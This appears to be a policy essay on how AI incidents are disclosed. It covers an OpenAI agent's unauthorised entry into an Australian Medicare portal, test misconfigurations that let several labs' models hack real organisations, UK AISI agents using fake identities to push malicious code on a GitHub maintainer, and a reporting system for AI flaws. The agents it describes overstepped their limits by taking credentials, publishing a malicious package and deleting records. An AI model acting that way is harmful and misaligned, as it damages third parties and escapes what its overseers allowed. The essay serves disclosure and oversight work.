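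The main problem with OpenAI's email to the Australian government is that it is about the vulnerability and mentions the break-in only as evidence for it. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* objects mostly to the tone, which is odd, but a more formal closing would not have got the email read any sooner.

OpenAI's email follows, almost line by line, the pattern of reports that security staff routinely receive from independent researchers. A researcher finds a hole in a website, creates a harmless file to prove it, and stops there. The researcher then writes to the public address, explains the problem, says that no personal data was touched, and offers to help. This is how coordinated disclosure should work, and the proper response is to queue the report and check the claim. Even the phrase "small test file" makes the agent sound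 like a careful tester, but it had gone where nobody had authorised it to go.

The email reported a vulnerability, but the more urgent problem was that an outsider had already used it twelve weeks earlier. Responding to an intrusion means saving the logs before they expire, changing passwords, looking for other files the intruder may have left, and telling the national cyber authorities. A careful reader could have worked out from the email that there had been an intrusion. But someone sorting through a shared inbox on a Friday afternoon may well stop reading at "vulnerability" and conclude that the agency only has a weakness to repair.

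### What Services Australia did with it

The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and the team found it 35.5 hours later, on Friday afternoon. Gallagher later admitted that staff checked the inbox only "once a day" and that it attracted hoaxes, and she accepted that the agency could manage it better. Daily checks don't explain the whole delay. If staff check at about the same time each day, they should have found the email at around 2pm on Thursday, after 11 or 12 hours. So either nobody checked that day or somebody did and passed over the email, which added about 24 hours to the wait.

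Services Australia also has a Cyber Security Operation Centre that works around the clock. Its analysts joined the case on the night of Monday 14 September. Analysts were presumably on duty when the email arrived four days earlier, but the public inbox was not connected to the centre, and outsiders had no other way to warn it.

After the email was found, the cybersecurity team began "triaging the notification" on Friday afternoon and "initial validation" started on Monday. That day Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". His wording was close to the email's, so he passed OpenAI's framing on to people who may never have seen the original. Staff were already strengthening the portal's defences by then. On Tuesday the team confirmed the vulnerability with help from the agency's penetration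 testers, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses.

The agency first passed the warning on five days after the email, when it told the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. A minister heard next, then Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on BBC reporting. By the ninth day, the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute had all heard. The institute, which deals with the risks of AI systems, learned of the hack from within the government more than a week after the email. Head Topics describes the hack as the first reported of its kind in the world.

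The agency needed to establish that the email really came from OpenAI, which it could have done with a phone call. It could then have confirmed that the hole existed while the calls to the cyber centre went ahead. Waiting for confirmation makes sense for an ordinary tip, since most agencies would not want to trouble a minister with every claim from a stranger. But here a large company was admitting to something its own system had done, and people rarely invent such admissions about themselves.

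The slow climb also created a risk that the public might hear before the government did. In some of the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before ministers were ready. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, together with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware points out that the framework puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. The omission looked bad afterwards, but the prime minister's office was not told until three days later, so if OpenAI had included the case, Albanese might have learned of it from the company's website.

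The formal warning never reached the police. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics.

### How much of the delay belongs to each side

OpenAI alone controlled the 29 days between its internal record and the email. It also chose where to send the email, how to frame it and what time to send it. It seems not to have checked whether anyone had read the message. Information Age's timeline lists no call or second email from the company in the day and a half before the team found the first.

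Services Australia is responsible for the missed check, the weekend, and the decision to finish its validation before telling anyone outside the agency. Together these caused days of delay, compared with weeks for OpenAI. The agency was also responding to the message it received, and a clearer one would probably have shortened every later step. Both organisations share responsibility for the 54 days of detection, but OpenAI bears more because it was running the agent and had a complete record of what it did.

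In remarks quoted by ITPro, Albanese complained about the time OpenAI took and separately about "the nature of the way that that notification occurred". He was right to separate the two, because if OpenAI had sent the same email to the same inbox on 13 August, the agency would have gained four weeks but might still have needed nine days to tell him. He also said Altman had conceded that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

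The government's side of the process is harder to judge from outside. The government commissioned a rapid review of the incident in September and published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, but not its findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. The tabled emails and texts record when people acted but seldom why. For instance, they do not explain what happened to the Thursday check.

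### OpenAI's apology and what it promised

OpenAI apologised in a public statement in late September and again, through Kwon, at the October hearing. It admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the Australian agencies up to date. Kwon told the committee that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

Some of the promised changes concern detection. OpenAI said it had tightened network restrictions on its research systems and expanded its monitoring. Kwon added that the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review could uncover break-ins that went undetected for far longer than 54 days. If it turned up a November 2025 incident in October 2026, the affected party would have been unaware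 of it for eleven months before the decision delay began.

OpenAI also promised to notify the affected parties immediately, update them regularly, and go through "all the right channels" so that several parts of a government hear of an incident. These promises respond to the complaints about when the warning was sent and to whom. The regular updates may matter more than they seem to, because they would have given OpenAI a chance to correct what it had written about credentials.

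It is hard to hold a company to "immediately" unless it specifies when the clock starts. If the clock starts once OpenAI has finished validating a case, the company could take another 29 days, as it did in August and September, and still keep its promise. If it starts when an employee first records that an agent has entered somebody else's system, the email would have been due on about 12 August. OpenAI's own account of its lesson suggests the earlier starting point, but Kwon did not give a number of hours or days. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, was slightly more specific at the same hearing, saying that his company would notify the Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" of detecting such activity. Anthropic had looked for an Australian case and found none, so Orr's statement could not be checked against one.

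### The other public bodies

The agents reached several other Australian public bodies, with less serious results. OpenAI's statement, as Gibson reproduces it, covers three of them:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool and obtained configuration details, logs and other technical information.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI was unsure how much of this was meant to be accessible.
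- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency, agents tried to get around the access controls and failed. The material they downloaded appears to have been public already, so this was closer to a near miss.

OpenAI later added the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, where a model researching wildfires had inferred technical details of a database that the service did not mean to expose. By the hearing on 6 October, the count had reached at least five federal and state websites.

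It is much less clear when each of these bodies heard. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the company had "notified the organizations" and was giving them technical information, but the published accounts give a date and hour only for the email to Services Australia. The decision delay in the state cases could have been shorter than 29 days or much longer. The delay is also uncertain for the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has informed worldwide. That total comes without names or dates, so people outside the company cannot tell, for example, whether American government agencies heard sooner than Australian ones.

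Separate notices would also hide the connection between the five cases. A crime-statistics bureau that learns that a model has read some of its configuration data will probably treat it as a small local problem. If OpenAI had sent the Australian Cyber Security Centre a single message in August covering all five cases, the centre would have seen that one company's agents were testing the limits of government websites across the country, and could have warned other agencies with similar sites.

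### What an urgent warning needs

OpenAI already has a way to get warnings read within the company. It pages whoever is on duty when there is a serious alert, and a staff member acknowledged the 20 September alert within three minutes. The company's email to the Australian government ten days earlier did not alert anyone on duty.

OpenAI could have cut the intake delay from 35.5 hours to minutes by telephoning the agency's operations centre at 2.42am. Finding the right number takes some work. A sender that can't find it can reasonably call the national cyber centre instead, which is more likely to know whom to ring. The warning should also name a person at the developer who will answer the phone during the recipient's working day. For an American company writing to Australia, that means someone on a night shift.

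A warning should include a severity label and the reason for it. The first line should state that an intrusion has happened, for instance: "An AI agent operated by OpenAI entered your server without permission on 19 June." The details of the vulnerability can follow. It is better to leave the method of entry out of a message to a shared inbox and give it once the right person is on the phone.

Labeling a warning "urgent" will not convince a reader who is used to hoaxes, because hoaxers do the same. The sender therefore needs to include something the recipient can check quickly. OpenAI's agent had created a file on the server. The recipient could have checked the file's name and the minute it was created against the server's logs, and so confirmed that the message was genuine well before the testers had finished with the vulnerability.

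A warning should ask for a reply within a set time, giving the name and role of the person replying. Without a reply, the sender cannot know whether someone who can act has read the warning. Neither an automatic receipt nor a reply from someone who can only forward the message counts as acknowledgement.

Before sending the first message, the sender should decide whom to contact next if no acknowledgement comes, so that nobody has to debate it while the hours pass. In the Medicare case the order might have been the operations centre, then the Australian Cyber Security Centre two hours later, then the office of the minister responsible. When the intrusion is into a government system, there is a good case for telling the first two at the same time. The cyber centre would then have known on 10 September, five days earlier than it did.

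A developer can't make an urgent phone call about every finding. If OpenAI had phoned more than 100 organisations in the middle of the night, including those from which an agent had taken only public statistics, the people on call would soon have learned to ignore its calls. Unauthorised entry into a private system justifies a phone call, but a report of the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare could have gone to an ordinary inbox, provided somebody followed it up.

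Such a warning could have saved most of the nine days between OpenAI sending its email and the news reaching the prime minister's office. It could not have shortened the 83 days before the email, and OpenAI already knew what its agent had done for the last 29 of those days.

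## When an outside tester stands between the developer and the victim

OpenAI ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so nobody else had any reason to send the warning. But developers also hire outside firms to test their models. If a model escapes during such a test and enters another company's server without permission, the incident involves that company, the developer that built the model, and the firm that was running it.

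Most of the known cases of 2026 involve Irregular, an Israeli start-up that runs hacking exercises for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error left them online, and models from all four developers got into the systems of real organisations. In several cases the made-up company had the same name as a real one.

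### A victim who is nobody's customer

The tester controls the computers running the exercise, so it is in the best position to record which outside addresses the model contacted. The developer may have transcripts of the model's actions and stated reasons. The victim has only its own logs and may have no reason to check them.

The tester and the developer can each have a defensible reason to leave the warning to the other. A tester may think its client should decide whether to disclose the model's behaviour, especially if the tester has promised to keep an unreleased model confidential. A developer may think the tester should deal with an accident on the tester's own network. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The victim has no contract with either company, so neither has a client asking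 whether anyone has given the warning.

The companies' public statements can also leave out the victim. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said all "relevant labs were notified in late July", but labs are Irregular's clients. In August, Irregular published a review of the incidents, in which it said it had no evidence that a customer's systems had been breached. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that this covered the AI developers and left out the third parties. The review did not mention whether anyone had warned those third parties.

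Google said "We ensured the three entities were made aware", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. Google did not say in that sentence who contacted the companies, but Sabin reports that its own security team did.

None of the published accounts shows that a warning failed because two companies were each waiting for the other to give it. The risk is real, though, because the companies had already misunderstood each other about something simpler, whether the test computers were online. Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. They had probably not agreed on who would warn an outside victim either.

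### The dates, and the gaps in them

In the table, "not given" means that the announcements and the press coverage of them leave the date out.

| Case (2026) | Harmful action | Tester knew | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, three companies (tester: Irregular) | May; days not given | Not given; by late July | Late July | Not given | 18 September |
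| Meta's model, one company (tester: Irregular) | Not given | Not given; by late July | Late July, by Irregular's account | Not given, nor whether anyone told it | 5 August |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations (tester: Irregular) | From April; days not given | 27 July, when Anthropic notified it | 24 July | 27 July for two; not given for the third | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case (same tester) | January; day not given | Not given | August; day not given | Not given | September; by the 19th |
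| Models from Anthropic and OpenAI (tester: UK AI Security Institute) | 25–28 July | 28 July | Not given | Days not given; GitHub before 4 August | 4 August |

Anthropic is the only developer in the table that published the date it warned a victim, and it did so only for its first three cases. Nobody outside the companies can calculate Google's or Meta's decision delay. This missing information matters most in Meta's case because, according to reporting by The Information that Gold cites, the model made changes inside the other company's systems, which the company would need to find and reverse. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts, but its statement on 5 August did not mention a warning to that company.

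### How Anthropic found its cases

OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations. The review began on Thursday 23 July, two days after the announcement, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents, and on Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations.

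The decision delay was therefore about three days, including a weekend, compared with at least 29 days in the Medicare case. The detection delay was much longer, since the earliest of the three incidents dates from April and so went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. The two organisations that Anthropic reached on the Monday had not detected anything themselves.

Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation on 30 July, six days after identifying the incident. It later wrote that it had notified all affected parties, but gave no date. It did not explain why the organisation was hard to reach, though a small firm may have no security contact.

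More than three organisations may have needed a warning. In one incident, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic traced one of them to a security company whose credentials the model then used. Anthropic sent PyPI's staff the technical details, but the July post does not mention whether anyone contacted the owners of the other 14 systems.

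The first account of the damage was also incomplete. In July Anthropic wrote that one model had extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In its later assessment, Anthropic added that this model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The victim needs to know about deleted records while its backups still contain them. If Anthropic learned of the deletion only during the longer review, it would have had to contact the victim again.

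Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case. The company had used AI agents to search because there was a lot of material and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, about seven months earlier.

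Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The earlier search had covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, and the company had been wrong about which runs those were. The request for METR's records helped to correct this before METR had investigated anything.

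### Whether one disclosure led to the next

OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's search. Its effect on the other developers is less direct, because Google and Meta heard about their cases from Irregular. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, after learning of the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic's message of 27 July gave Irregular a more specific reason to check, since it concerned Irregular's own test computers. If Irregular was responding to that message, it told its other clients within four days. OpenAI (2026) published an account of its own case involving Irregular on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its case the next day.

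Those four days were short compared with the months in which nobody had noticed anything. A tester that works for several developers can check all of their runs for the same mistake, whereas each developer can check only its own. The faulty set-up affected more than one developer, and only Irregular knew which ones. In its post, Anthropic urged other labs to review their records, but a lab would have had to read the post, take the advice and know where to look.

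Irregular disclosed much less in public. When a reporter asked in early August whether the fault had affected other clients, the company replied that its investigation was continuing and that it could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but its answer left readers aware of only three affected clients when there were at least four.

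Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that Google's case became public only on 18 September, about seven weeks after Google heard of it, and only because the Wall Street Journal asked. Google told the Guardian, whose report The Irish Times carried, that it had not felt obliged to disclose the hacks because they had harmed nobody. Another of its reasons was that its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says the model stopped in all three cases once it had identified the company as real.

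These are fair arguments against an urgent public announcement. Anthropic had already described the fault in Irregular's tests on 30 July, so other developers lost little by not hearing about Gemini. The arguments are much weaker as reasons to delay telling the three companies. Gemini had guessed a password at one of them and found credentials for the other two in public repositories. Anyone else could have done the same from May until the companies changed their passwords, regardless of how well Gemini behaved. Google has not published when the companies heard, so they may have waited two months or four. NDTV Profit reports that Google also told authorities, but does not say which ones or when.

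### When the tester is a government body

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had its own case in the same week. It had given the models it was testing internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse, to test their full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

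The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring of network traffic flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Detection took at most about three days, compared with months in the Irregular cases, even though AISI had no monitor on the test itself. AISI concedes that a purpose-built monitor could have caught the agents sooner.

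AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day of the alert, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, which summarises AISI's technical report. AISI informed GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had dealt with. It also contacted other affected parties. The account does not date these private warnings, but any sent before publication came within a week of the alert.

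A week is short by the standards of 2026, but it could still be too long for some people. The agent had sent files and messages to real developers in an attempt to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Anyone who had opened such a file needed to be told the same day. The maintainer had already spotted the bad code, but could not have known that the supposedly different people arguing for it were one AI agent in a British government test. A maintainer who thinks a criminal group is behind such an attempt may spend days checking the rest of the project.

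AISI already had a way to reach the maintainer, the person it most needed to warn, because the agent had been writing to them through GitHub. A public comment there would have revealed the incident early, but GitHub could have passed on a private message within hours. AISI reached another government body on the first day, perhaps because it already had a routine for doing so.

AISI warned people itself, although other organisations had built both models. Anthropic also gave the warnings itself in its first three cases, although another company had run the tests. Both arrangements worked tolerably well, but a developer and a tester that each know of only one of them could easily disagree about which of them should give the warning.

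### What a testing contract should settle

The developer and the tester can agree by contract, before a test begins, on who warns a victim. Such a term matters all the more because no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, as Fischer and Presta note. Anthropic's July and August posts do not cite one, nor do the statements by Google, Meta and Irregular quoted in the press.

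In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organisation now testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal off the test environment, confirm before each evaluation that it is sealed, and tell the model which systems are out of bounds. A monitor must watch each run and, if the model breaks those limits, alert a person and end the exercise. The published practices do not cover what that person should do if the model has already entered a third party's server, whom to call, or how soon.

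Other guidance is coming. OpenAI has promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls, and Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents* reports that the company is revising its rules for stopping high-risk tests and escalating problems. Irregular is preparing a paper on safe testing. According to Muncaster, the draft principles for SAFE, the industry exchange proposed in August, include "timely notification" of affected organisations, but that phrase leaves open whether the tester or the developer should notify them.

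The simplest rule would make whichever company first sees a record of the break-in responsible for warning the victim. Suppose an analyst at the tester finds at six on a Friday evening that a model has logged in to a real firm's server. She phones the firm and then the developer's duty officer. The developer has four hours to confirm that the firm has the message. If it can't, it calls the firm itself. At worst, the firm spends a few minutes on a second call about the same break-in.

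A drawback of this rule is that the first company to notice may have only some of the facts. The tester might know the address but not what the model did there, while the developer might have the transcript but not the network logs. That company can still make the first call without the rest, and the contract can require both companies to keep their records and share them for the fuller message.

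A 24-hour limit on giving warning looks achievable for a single test. AISI stopped its runs within an hour and briefed the national cyber authorities the same day. Under this limit, Anthropic would have had to call the three organisations on Saturday 25 July instead of Monday, which would have been inconvenient but possible. The 24 hours should start when an employee of either company first sees the record of the entry, without waiting for validation.

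The contract also has to exempt these warnings from its confidentiality clause. Otherwise the analyst might need the client's permission to tell a victim that the client's secret model was in the victim's server, and the client's lawyers may be unavailable outside working hours. The same exemption should let a tester warn its other clients about a fault in a shared set-up without naming the client whose test exposed it.

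Lawyers will worry that a phone call admits liability. The Record notes that the Irregular cases could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. The developer and the tester could agree in advance how to divide the cost of a break-in, and that making the call won't change either company's share. Neither would then gain by waiting for the other to go first. The victim could still bring claims, and a prosecutor could still bring charges, so some hesitation would probably remain.

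These terms would not have helped the three companies that Gemini entered in May until somebody checked the logs, which seems to have taken between eight and thirteen weeks. A contract therefore needs a second deadline, for checking the logs after each run. Irregular argued in its August review that there is too much traffic for people to read and that existing tools raise too many false alarms because the models are supposed to be hacking. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec answered in The Record that such monitoring is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". A narrower check would avoid much of the difficulty. In a test that should have no internet connection, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, and a program can find it the same day without judging whether the model was hacking anyone.

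## Reporting a fault in another company's AI system

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's model before it has hurt anybody usually has to report it through a web form, whereas a tester that finds a break-in in its logs can phone the victim. A flaw that affects several developers' models has to be reported on a separate form for each developer.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a prompt that gets her employer's model to abandon its safety rules, then discovers that the same jailbreak works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. She can raise the problem with her own colleagues in person, but the other three companies don't know her, and she works for a competitor.

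### Three developers and four forms

For the *FLARE-AI* survey, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran four of them, and security bodies and public databases ran most of the rest. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people who worked for AI developers. They identified five design problems:

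- Reporters have trouble finding the right form and learning what will happen to a report.
- It is often unclear which flaws a form covers, and each organisation classifies them differently.
- The forms collect different information and often leave out what the recipient needs.
- Recipients rarely share reports or coordinate repairs with others.
- Few systems offer guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

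A researcher's first problem is finding out where to report the fault. Many of the AI researchers in the study did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. This confusion helps explain why so many jailbreaks are posted on social media, where the developer learns of them at the same time as anyone who wants to misuse them.

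The table shows the forms she is most likely to consider, as the survey recorded them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that run reporting programmes for others, and MITRE is an American non-profit that keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Form | Accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
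| OpenAI, "Report Content" | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |

She may struggle to tell whether her jailbreak belongs on any of them. It has not caused an incident, because she has tried it only at her desk, and whether it counts as a vulnerability depends on the company. Google, for example, recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it handles complaints about a model's content elsewhere. At OpenAI, more than one route may cover the same problem.

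If she takes the security route at each company, she has 17 or 18 required fields to fill in, and a copy to CERT/CC adds another 13. She could type all that in an afternoon, but it would be a greater burden to read three sets of rules about what she may publish and then keep up three separate conversations, probably alongside her regular job.

The forms used by the twelve systems have between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted plenty of information so that they could rank reports quickly, while reporters wanted as little work as possible. Longer forms can give recipients the detail they need to understand and fix a flaw, but recipients won't hear of the flaw if the finder gives up partway through.

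Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports, which matters to someone whose employer might object to her contacting a competitor. Nine allow public disclosure. Researchers complained that such terms were unclear, which may deter some of them from reporting.

The fifth problem arises mostly with models that produce images. If a jailbreak gets such a model to produce sexual images of children, it may be illegal to keep or send a screenshot as evidence. Of the twelve, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, had guidance on this in its form, though Google's programme directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

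### After she presses "submit"

Someone at each company now has to reproduce the jailbreak. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and where she was. Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through their own programs, or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. A jailbreak that works in one of these may fail in another. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave an open box for everything else, so an engineer may have to write back days later for details the reporter could have included in her report.

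Recipients also want to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how quickly they must act. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms collected this information.

If she is short of time, she might report the jailbreak to OpenAI alone and trust it to tell the others. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Eight of the twelve systems, including the Anthropic and Google forms and OpenAI's security form, do involve coordination with other organisations, but presumably with organisations of other kinds.

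They attribute this partly to competition. A developer that forwards the jailbreak before fixing its own model gives a rival a working attack on the developer's product. If it waits until after the fix, it spends staff time helping a rival. The forms also have different terms for what the recipient may share, and there is no common format that would let one company's system read another's reports. A developer therefore has little reason to pass a report on unless it has agreed to do so through an industry body.

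A researcher who finds a fault shared by several companies' models has to warn every affected developer herself, including any whose models she has not tried. The order of repairs also matters, because if OpenAI fixes its model within a week and announces it, anyone can try the same prompt on Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC could arrange a common publication date, as it does for software, but at the moment the researcher would first have to compile the list of developers.

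### One report for many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, Shayne Longpre, set out the plan behind FLARE-AI. It proposed three measures: standard flaw reports, with agreed rules of conduct for researchers; disclosure programmes at developers that accept many kinds of flaw and give the people who find them a safe harbour; and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard report and the shared infrastructure.

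A FLARE-AI user first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, FLARE-AI directs the user to the appropriate authorities and does not take the report. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has about 30.

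The software then produces a report that both people and machines can read. The researcher can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. When she names an affected model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer and the relevant coordinators to the recipients. It sends the report directly to a recipient's computer system if a connection exists, and otherwise to an official email address. By default it keeps no copy, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

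For the researcher with her three developers, this replaces 17 or 18 compulsory fields with six. It also makes her less likely to leave out a developer, although the software can only add the makers of models that somebody has named.

CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, the OECD, the AI Incident Database, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped with the design. Longpre and colleagues write that several of these organisations have committed to connecting to the routing system, and they name CERT, MITRE and Hugging Face as partners in distributing reports. A developer that isn't connected receives a FLARE-AI report as one more email in an official inbox. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal waited in that kind of inbox for a day and a half.

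FLARE-AI does not guarantee a response time, has no emergency line, and does not produce the formal notices that regulators require. It can shorten the decision delay, because finders are more likely to report promptly when reporting takes less work, but it does little about the intake delay. The opening question about harm could in principle help with that if a "yes" paged whoever is on duty at the developer, but the developer would need to have someone on duty and to have agreed to accept such pages.

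FLARE-AI does not yet seem to be in regular use. Longpre and colleagues describe it as an early demo on a public website. Security researchers used prototypes to write up real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to improvements such as an "unknown" option for people who don't have an answer. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs, and they give no example of a developer acting on a report sent through it. For now, the researcher should probably use FLARE-AI to write her report and then check herself that each developer has received it.

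### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released to the public. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected organisations and which is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Fable 5 has extra safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

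Within days, the finding had reached the US government and Anthropic had switched off both models.

| 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers find the jailbreak |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells White House officials and then the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 5.21pm | Anthropic receives an order under export-control law barring foreign nationals from using either model |
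| 12 June, about 10pm | Users lose access |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

The public went without Fable 5 for a little over 18 days. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) credits Amazon's researchers with finding the problem, but it is less clear whom they told first. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before describing Jassy's conversations with officials. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) begins with Amazon's call to the administration on the Thursday night and mentions no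 earlier notice.

None of these accounts gives a date or time for the message to Anthropic, and neither has Anthropic. In its announcement on the evening of 12 June, which IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reprints at length, the company said it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It did not say who had sent the report or when. Anthropic therefore learned of the jailbreak between the release on 9 June and that evening. Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government, but the public record doesn't confirm this. Herrera and Nolan relied partly on people familiar with Amazon, which would prefer to be seen as having told its partner first.

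Accounts of how the government got involved also differ. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled call about something else, then followed officials' advice to take it to Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source, quoted by Politico, who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. If the government did ask for feedback, Amazon was partly responding to its request, and Amazon's researchers were in a very different position from someone who decides alone to report a competitor.

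Whatever prompted it, the escalation was fast. Jassy could bypass the inbox by speaking directly to Bessent, a cabinet member. They spoke on Thursday, and the Commerce Department issued its order on Friday afternoon. News of the Medicare break-in, a much clearer case of harm, took nine days after OpenAI's email to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

The government's warning to Anthropic was less orderly. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts may be true, but the two sides disagreed about what the company had heard and when.

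### How serious the jailbreak was

They disagreed just as much about whether the jailbreak mattered. In its first announcement, Anthropic described the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In a post on 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code.

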